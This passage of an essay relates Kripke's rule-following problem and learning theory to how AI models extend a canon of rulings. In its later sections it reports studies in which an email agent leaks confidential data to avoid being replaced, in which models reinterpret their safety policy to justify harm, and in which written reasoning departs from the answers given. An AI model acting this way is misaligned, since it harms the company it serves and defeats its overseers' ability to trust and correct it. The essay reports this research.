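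A published canon of landmark cases meets none of these conditions. Lawyers remember a case because it was unusual or changed something, and the park's keepers picked cases that differ from the bus in an informative way, so neither list is a random sample. Judges also decide later landmarks in the light of earlier ones, so the cases are not independent. The cases are all from the past, while the keepers want to know about future ones. And a system trained on public text has very probably read about *Donoghue v Stevenson*, including who won. Even if the four park rulings had been random and unseen, four correct answers would only have put the error rate below about 53 per cent.

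Even a proper random test gives little information about rare cases. Suppose again that people dispute 10 of the 10,000 arrivals at the gate each year. An interpreter that got all ten wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and it would pass the test of 300 cases about 74 per cent of the time. The keepers would need about 3,000 cases to detect its errors reliably. They could add disputed cases on purpose, but they would then have to correct for the extra cases to estimate the error rate at the gate.

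The test also covers only the period from which the cases come. An interpreter that follows the motal rule, which departs from the plain one only in 2050, would pass any number of cases drawn in 2049. Barman and colleagues ask, in the sceptic's terms, what justifies assuming that an unbounded future has the same distribution as the sample.

Random cases can also help to choose a rule, and here the class matters again. According to a standard result set out in *Reasoning with random sets* (2024), if the true rule belongs to a finite class H, a learner needs at least

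(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples to be sure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the rule it picks has an error rate of at most ε. For the 243 rules, 95 per cent confidence and a 1 per cent error rate, that comes to 849 cases. The number is larger than 300 because it has to cover every rule that a learner might pick after seeing the cases, while the test of 300 concerns one system fixed beforehand.

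With no limit on the rules except the five features, the same formula gives 2,518 cases for more than four billion rules. So few are enough because there are only 32 types, and after 2,518 random arrivals nearly everyone who comes to the gate will be of a type that already has a ruling. The result gives no guarantee about a type that has not yet come up.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are about cases unlike any in the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Somebody has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers for those two. Whatever method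 she uses, she will get both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Averaged over all four, every method does as well as guessing.

The same holds for the 28 open types in the park. An interpreter that extends the rulings sensibly and one that always does the opposite would each get 14 of them right, averaged over all the rules that fit the canon. Wolpert concluded that, without further assumptions, all learning algorithms are equivalent.

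Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it relies on giving every possibility the same weight, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. They think Wolpert needs to justify this assumption and has not. Their objection seems right, and much the same one applies to Arvan's argument from the number of misaligned rules.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the weaker claim that every method which goes from data alone to a conclusion fails in some situation where another method would have succeeded. An interpreter that always adopts the shortest rule would do well in a town with a plain ban on motors and badly in one with an exception for private, occupied machines. So there is no unbiased way to read a canon. They propose treating the class of rules as a second input, which the user supplies along with the data. Some methods provably make good use of whatever class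 they are given, but the proof does not determine which class to supply. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies this to the preference for simple rules and likewise justifies that preference only relative to a class.

### Learning in the limit

Philosophers and computer scientists who follow Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold ask whether a learner whose data never run out would eventually settle on the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) begins with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. If the first raven is black, she can declare that all ravens are black, and withdraw the claim if she ever meets one of another colour. Whatever the ravens are like, she will end up with the right answer and keep it. A cautious colleague who never goes beyond the evidence will never give the right answer if all ravens are black.

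The method also works on a version of Goodman's riddle. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or, for some date t, they are all grue with that date. A learner who says "green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then adopts the grue hypothesis for that date, will reach the correct hypothesis after at most one change of mind. A learner who always expects the next emerald to be blue never arrives at "green", even if all emeralds are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to follow the same policy in her own words, so the recommendation does not depend on vocabulary. But it depends on which hypotheses are candidates, and according to the encyclopedia, other sets of candidates favour predicting grue.

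The learner ends up right without ever knowing it, or, as the encyclopedia quotes William James, "no bell tolls". However many green emeralds she has seen, the switch to blue could still come later, so "All emeralds are green" has no finite teaching sequence in this class. Each grue hypothesis does have one, which ends with the first blue emerald. An interpreter of the park rule could likewise follow the plain rule and switch if a reversal came. But it would have to keep receiving rulings, and the keepers closed their list.

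Barman and colleagues argue that learning in the limit does not answer Kripke. The method assumes that the words in a hypothesis keep the same meaning as the learner checks more cases, and the sceptic disputes that assumption. A blue emerald refutes "all emeralds are green" only if "green" still applies to the same things. Likewise, turning away a hire bicycle from the park in 2050 is a reversal only if "hire bicycle" and "barred" still mean what they meant in the canon.

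The theory does not explain what makes a word mean one thing and not another, because it assumes that the candidate hypotheses are already understood. When people agree on what their words mean, it is still useful for the evidential question of which hypothesis is true.

Barman and colleagues also cite a theorem that a learner cannot learn even a simple universal claim with one change of mind if its training leaves it giving roughly equal probability to any two cases outside its data. This assumption is close to Wolpert's equal weighting, and the same reply applies, since nobody has shown that a learner must weigh cases this way. Experiments, including those that Barman and colleagues ran, are needed to determine whether trained models come close to doing so.

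### Who fixes the class

The mathematics thus replaces the question of which rule the authors meant with the questions of which rules they could have meant and which cases will arise. An interpreter cannot answer either from the list of rulings.

Someone who trusts simplicity could limit rules to four symbols. Only one rule then fits the canon, but whether it bars the wheelchair still depends on whether the basic word is "motorised" or "motor vehicle".

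The drafters could describe the class of rules, as they did in the example of the 243 rules, by saying which features matter and whether the ban has one clause or several. This seems to be the most useful part of the intent view. But drafters who agreed only on the words of the ban may not agree on the class either.

A community already limits the class of candidate rules in practice. No gatekeeper considers a rule that reverses in 2050, and no lawyer considers one about people called MacPherson. These limits are probably wiser than any the authors could write down, but because they are unwritten, the keepers cannot give them to a machine. The keepers can, however, show people the machine's proposed rules and see which ones they find absurd.

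People who reason by comparing precedents supply a list of factors and the side that each one favours. The a fortiori constraint then leaves 2,356 possible rules for the park, which they accept because they never expected the canon to determine a single rule.

None of the views lets us predict which cases will arise. When a new kind of case comes up, people can record new features and enlarge the class of candidate rules, but a canon that used to fit only one rule may then fit several.

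The calculations do not refute the sceptic, who has no class of rules to offer. Goldman and Kearns begin with a teacher who already has a rule in mind, and Kripke asks what having it in mind consists in. If the canon's authors describe the class, the sceptic can question their words just as he questioned "nothing else" in the first interpreter's note. The reduction from 243 rules to one is correct whatever the answer to Kripke's question. It shows that four rulings identify the authors' rule if that rule is in the class. Whether it is in the class depends on a fact about the authors that the proof assumes.

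## How trained AI models extend the same examples

Training a neural network always produces one particular system, even though nobody gives the network a list of 243 permitted rules. Once engineers save the weights, the system will give an answer for the powered wheelchair, even if none of its examples resembled one. Something in the training favoured that answer, and researchers can find out what it was by training models on the same examples and varying everything else.

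### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual name in the field. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. In one test, they repeatedly trained a model to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models scored similarly on ordinary test data but differently on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The examples allowed more than one rule, and which one a model learned depended on its random starting point, which is no reason to think that rule is the right one.

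*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) turned this accident into a method. It trains several models at once and requires them to match on familiar data while differing elsewhere. The number of models that can meet this requirement indicates how far the data are from fixing a unique solution. The keepers of a canon could likewise train a group of interpreters to reproduce all four park rulings but disagree about everything else, then see which cases split them. The wheelchair would probably be among those cases, even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. The method does not indicate which interpreter is right, and *Predicting is not Understanding* concludes that an underspecified task needs further information about the task itself. It also warns that a model may do well on one unfamiliar test by luck.

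A system can also do well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, even when its designers specified the right one (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). The standard example is a video game agent that earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, the coin lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ran to the end anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the case to point out that nothing was wrong with the reward.

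*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which a system becomes incompetent in unfamiliar conditions. The two need different remedies, because a system with the wrong goal will reach it more reliably if it plans better. A keeper would notice an interpreter that answers the wheelchair case with nonsense, but might miss the error in one that bars the wheelchair for a fluent, mistaken reason. Experiments on addition mostly show incompetence, while experiments on values show something closer to the coin example, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal.

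### Numbers longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues tested Kripke's addition example on language models. They fine-tuned six small models on 50,000 addition problems each, with numbers up to a set length, and tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the percentage correct after ordinary training on text, and the second is the percentage correct after training with an added component that encodes the size and digits of each number.

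| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 58.3 | 0.0 / 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 59.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 / 99.3 | 15.9 / 59.3 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 / 97.7 | 0.1 / 26.7 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 / 98.5 | 0.0 / 73.4 | 0.0 / 10.4 |
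| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 / 99.1 | 13.6 / 33.6 | 2.3 / 8.2 |

With the added component, every model was nearly perfect on the lengths it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed within four more digits. A steady rate of mistakes per digit can't explain this, because two more digits would then have lowered Lucie-7B's score by a few percentage points at most, and it fell from 98.6 to 13.6. Like quus, what the models learned agrees with addition up to a boundary set by past cases.

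The resemblance to quus is limited. Quus has a definite answer past the boundary, and Kripke's sceptical argument does not depend on anyone making a mistake. It seems more natural to say that these models fail at addition than that they succeed at something else, though we say this because we know what their trainers wanted.

Barman and colleagues tried six remedies from the literature, including components for encoding numbers and a positional scheme that tells the model which column each digit belongs to. With the positional scheme, Qwen3-0.6B got 34.2 per cent of sums right at three to four extra digits, compared with none after ordinary training. Training another model on every intermediate step of a task, and not only on final answers, also moved the point of collapse further out, but none of the remedies removed the collapse. Barman and colleagues take the gains as support for their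 diagnosis, because each came from structure that somebody had added to the examples. A defender of simplicity could read the same results more favourably, as showing that what is easy for a network to represent affects how it continues a series, and that engineers can change what is easy.

Another remedy was to state the rule in the prompt. The task was to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive, and the instruction was to assume that they are and switch to "false" at the first negative one. This helped Llama-3.1-70B on short and moderate sequences, but the model still failed on long ones.

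In a further experiment, models received a complete procedure for adding digit by digit and had to write down the state of the calculation at each step. Qwen3-32B scored 90 per cent on five-digit numbers but 39 per cent on 35-digit ones. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, its written steps lead to 100,000, but it gave the right answer, 96,460, which must have come from some other process. People who maintain a canon and store reasons with the rulings should expect the same gap between an AI interpreter's written reasoning and its decisions.

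Grade-school word problems gave similar results. Barman and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and SmolLM families, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model turned a story, such as one about selling eggs, into a formula and then applied its own formula to a matching story with different numbers. With numbers of ordinary size, Qwen3-32B solved 86.9 per cent of the 214 matching stories. When the largest quantity in each story had 13 digits, it solved 43.5 per cent, although it still wrote the correct formula about as often as before. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. These models could state the general rule but often failed to apply it to the larger numbers.

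### Stronger models and calculators

All of these models are fairly small by current standards, and the Qwen3 models ran without tools and with their step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. Companies have since released newer models, which may start making errors at different lengths.

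Most of the errors were ordinary slips in which the model either shifted one number a few places sideways or got a carry wrong where a column summed to 9 or 10. These slips account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. The carrying errors are consistent with each column that sums to 9 or 10 having the same small, independent chance of going wrong. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are of this kind. A system that slipped on one in a hundred of them would get about 83 per cent of hundred-digit sums right, even though the only rule it followed was addition. The people in Kripke's argument who forget to carry are also following the rule for addition.

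GPT-5 also did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the model receives them, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. The rule of addition does not depend on multiples of three. An AI interpreter's rulings on wheelchairs could likewise depend on how its software splits a clerk's description, which no keeper would think to record.

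Tools improve these results a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to add the numbers. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the program or from copying the result wrongly. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models to multiply by reading and writing digits one step at a time in an external memory. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, the Mamba models, which use a different design from the usual transformer, stayed highly accurate on numbers of up to a thousand digits. Versions trained without the tool hardly generalised to longer numbers.

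So a finite set of examples led a trained system to the intended rule, at least for sums up to a hundred times as long as the longest example. The examples were enough because each showed a small step that recurs in sums of every length, and the tool left the model few other ways to proceed. In effect, the designers had narrowed the set of rules the model could learn. Doing the same for the park rule is harder, because every programming language has an operation for addition but none has one for deciding what counts as a vehicle in the park.

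### Two explanations of the same cheeses

In arithmetic everyone agrees on the intended rule, but in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied examples that support more than one. Their training data were conversations in which an AI assistant expresses tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Those tastes would fit someone who likes cheap and accessible things, someone who likes American things, or someone who has opinions only about cheese.

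The experiment used two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B, neither of which had yet been trained to act as an assistant. Each copy first trained on a large, varied set of artificial documents discussing a *model spec*, a text that describes how an AI system should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to attachment to America. Both copies then trained in the same way on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability spec consistently preferred the more affordable items in fields the conversations never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

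Both copies were trained on identical examples and shared the network's general preference for simple patterns, so neither factor can explain why they learned different rules. The difference came from the explanations they had read beforehand. This is the best experimental support so far for the intent view's advice to record reasons. Goodman would also have had an explanation, which is that one copy had repeatedly seen "affordable" used as a word to generalise with and the other had seen "American", so each extended the examples with the word that was better entrenched for it.

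Copies trained on the documents and then given ordinary assistant training without the cheese conversations showed the values more weakly than copies that also had the cheese conversations. So the examples strengthened whichever value the documents favoured, even though the examples themselves fit both.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on behaviour that matters more. A model working as a company's email agent finds out that the company may replace it and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. Qwen2.5-32B still misbehaved in 48 per cent of cases after training on short conversations that followed the spec and included written reasoning. When training began with the explanatory documents, it misbehaved in 5 per cent of cases. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 14 and 7 per cent.

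Giving reasons also reduced the number of examples needed. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B did about as well with a fortieth of the example conversations. But with very many examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. A long enough list of cases may therefore work as well without the documents, at least on a test that a model can eventually pass completely, but the keepers' list has only four cases.

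### Reasons against sub-rules

A founding text could guide later interpreters with fuller reasons or with more detailed rules. Li and colleagues compared the two by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many sub-rules. The second and third were equally long, so length alone could not explain a difference between them. Models trained with either of the longer specs misbehaved less in the email tests than models trained with only the rules.

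The bare rules also led to what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy in its written reasoning to justify a harmful act. The table gives the rates.

| Model | Bare rules | Rules with sub-rules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse resembles the restrictive reinterpretation that lets a court escape a precedent while claiming to follow it. Stating the reason for a rule made this misuse rarer in these models, and reduced it more than adding sub-rules of equal length did. The sceptic is still right that reasons need interpreting too, but the models exploited this far less often. For Qwen3, the gap between reasons and sub-rules was only two percentage points, so the evidence that reasons work better comes mainly from the other model.

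The comparison does not show that reasons work better than rulings, because none of the three specs Li and colleagues tested was a list of decided cases, with or without reasons. A sub-rule is not a ruling, because it is a general sentence that covers many cases and a ruling decides only one. The email tests also have an answer nearly everyone would accept, since no sensible reader of a safety policy thinks it permits leaking data to avoid replacement. They measure whether a model finds excuses. Honest readers may disagree about the wheelchair, and a spec could stop a model from finding excuses without settling that case. An obvious next experiment would give three copies of a model the park's four rulings, the first with reasons, the second without, and the third with enough extra rulings to match the length of the reasons, and then compare their answers on the open types.

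How long the effect of such documents lasts is also uncertain. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used artificial documents to instil compassion for animals in the same Llama model, and the effect faded after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after further reasoning training. In more realistic conversations and tasks, training on documents about well-behaved AI made little difference compared with training on the misaligned ones. Those documents described how AI systems behave and did not explain a set of rules, so the results don't directly contradict Li and colleagues. But an AI interpreter of a founding text would go through many rounds of later training, and if it lost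 the reasons while still remembering the four outcomes, testing it on the canon would not reveal the loss.

### Five judges and fifty-six rules

A court's rulings depend on who the judges are, and language models' judgments about written rules seem to depend on which model makes them. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and asked five open models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 2-27B and Gemma 3-27B) whether responses in real user conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed with one another in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations for a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, and for another about desiring only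 humanity's benefit.

These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because one differing answer out of five is enough to break consensus. If each model departed from the common answer only 13 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the five would still lack consensus in half of the cases. But the people who maintain a canon rely on one interpreter at a time, and replacing one of these models with another would change many rulings on the same text.

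The models differed partly in how broadly they read a rule. He and colleagues asked each model to apply every rule narrowly, broadly, and with no instruction about breadth. By default, all five leaned towards broad readings to different degrees, though most favoured narrow readings on a few rules. Giving all five the same interpretive instruction generally brought their answers closer together on the five most disputed rules. This is some evidence that disciplining rules constrain judges, as Fiss argued against Fish, but the evidence is modest because only a few of the twelve instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

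Rewriting the rules worked better. An automatic procedure revised five disputed rules until one model, reading each of them in twelve different ways, gave nearly the same answer every time. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the revised rule requires only that they not "promote or condone" them. A measure of disagreement that is zero when all readings agree fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But a soup recipe obeys the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, which demands active opposition. Seven human annotators checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in those that He and colleagues selected. He and colleagues say that the procedure doesn't guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended. A community of interpreters can reach consensus by switching, without saying so, to a text that is easier to agree on.

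### Where a text pulls two ways

Models disagree more where a text requires two things at once. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural areas less, which sets fairness against business success. They gave the requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 of the requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

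Differences between the companies' specs don't seem to explain all of the disagreement. Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which has published its spec. Where the twelve disagreed strongly, it was 5 to 13 times more common for all five OpenAI models to break that spec. The most likely explanation is that the spec contradicts itself or doesn't decide these cases. For example, it tells models both to assume good intentions and to withhold dangerous information, and these instructions conflict when a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal.

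Zhang and colleagues also had three models judge whether answers complied with the spec. The models' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, two judges cited the spec accurately but reached opposite verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved an answer that pushed back against the user, because the spec calls for the model to act like a conscientious employee. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the same answer, because the user had only asked for a text change, which the spec allows.

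The requests were designed to be hard, so the totals don't describe everyday use. The list of values came from conversations with Claude models, and Claude models did most of the scoring, which may have skewed the results. Zhang and colleagues also caution that models differ for reasons other than gaps in their specs.

The keepers could also use this kind of disagreement to choose which invented arrivals at the park gate to ask the authors about, but they would miss any case on which every interpreter makes the same mistake.

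### Models that are wrong together

Language models from different companies learn from much the same public text, and they make many of the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so random choice would have put about 23 per cent of the models on the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models may be less useful for checking one another.

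Shared training data is only one possible reason that models make the same mistakes. Another is that a well-written test contains tempting wrong answers, which human candidates fall for too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It suggests overlapping data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as explanations. But part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. Three forecasters who answered "about 50 per cent" to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors without any common bias, because all three would be far too low whenever an event happened and far too high whenever it didn't.

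When a ruling has only two possible outcomes, any two models that get it wrong must agree, so the accuracy of a majority depends on how often the models are wrong on the same cases. Suppose again that nine interpreters are each right 80 per cent of the time, but that half of each one's errors come from a misunderstanding common to all nine. A majority of them is then right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if their errors were independent. Adding more interpreters can't raise the figure above 90 per cent, because they all give the same wrong answer in the remaining tenth of cases.

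Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that when a term has several legitimate meanings, a language model often picks one and presents it as the answer. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. If people send every such question to similar systems, they may get the same reading everywhere without anyone having argued for it. But the experiments with written rules show that models still read many terms differently from one another, so this uniformity is so far only a risk for some terms.

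Agreement that comes from shared data is not always a fault. On the community view, a model that learned "vehicle" from millions of people's sentences learned it from the right source, and several models that agree may have learned the same practice. On the intent view, their agreement is evidence of what the rule means only if its authors used the word as everybody does. Suppose the rule's authors had told the park keepers that a ridden horse counts as a vehicle, because horses had injured people on the paths. Five systems trained by five companies would probably all still let the horse in, and their agreement would be evidence only of how English speakers use the word.

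The keepers can separate the two by testing a system that has never received the canon or the authors' reasons. Li and colleagues similarly compared models that had only the documents, or only the examples, with models that had both. If a model given only the rule "No vehicles in the park" also bars the bus and the tracked machine and admits the bicycle and the ambulance, then a model can pass the keepers' test without having learned anything from the first interpreter. Most current models would probably give these rulings, since most English speakers would. The horse would be a more informative entry in the canon than the bus, because a system that bars it has probably learned to do so from the authors.
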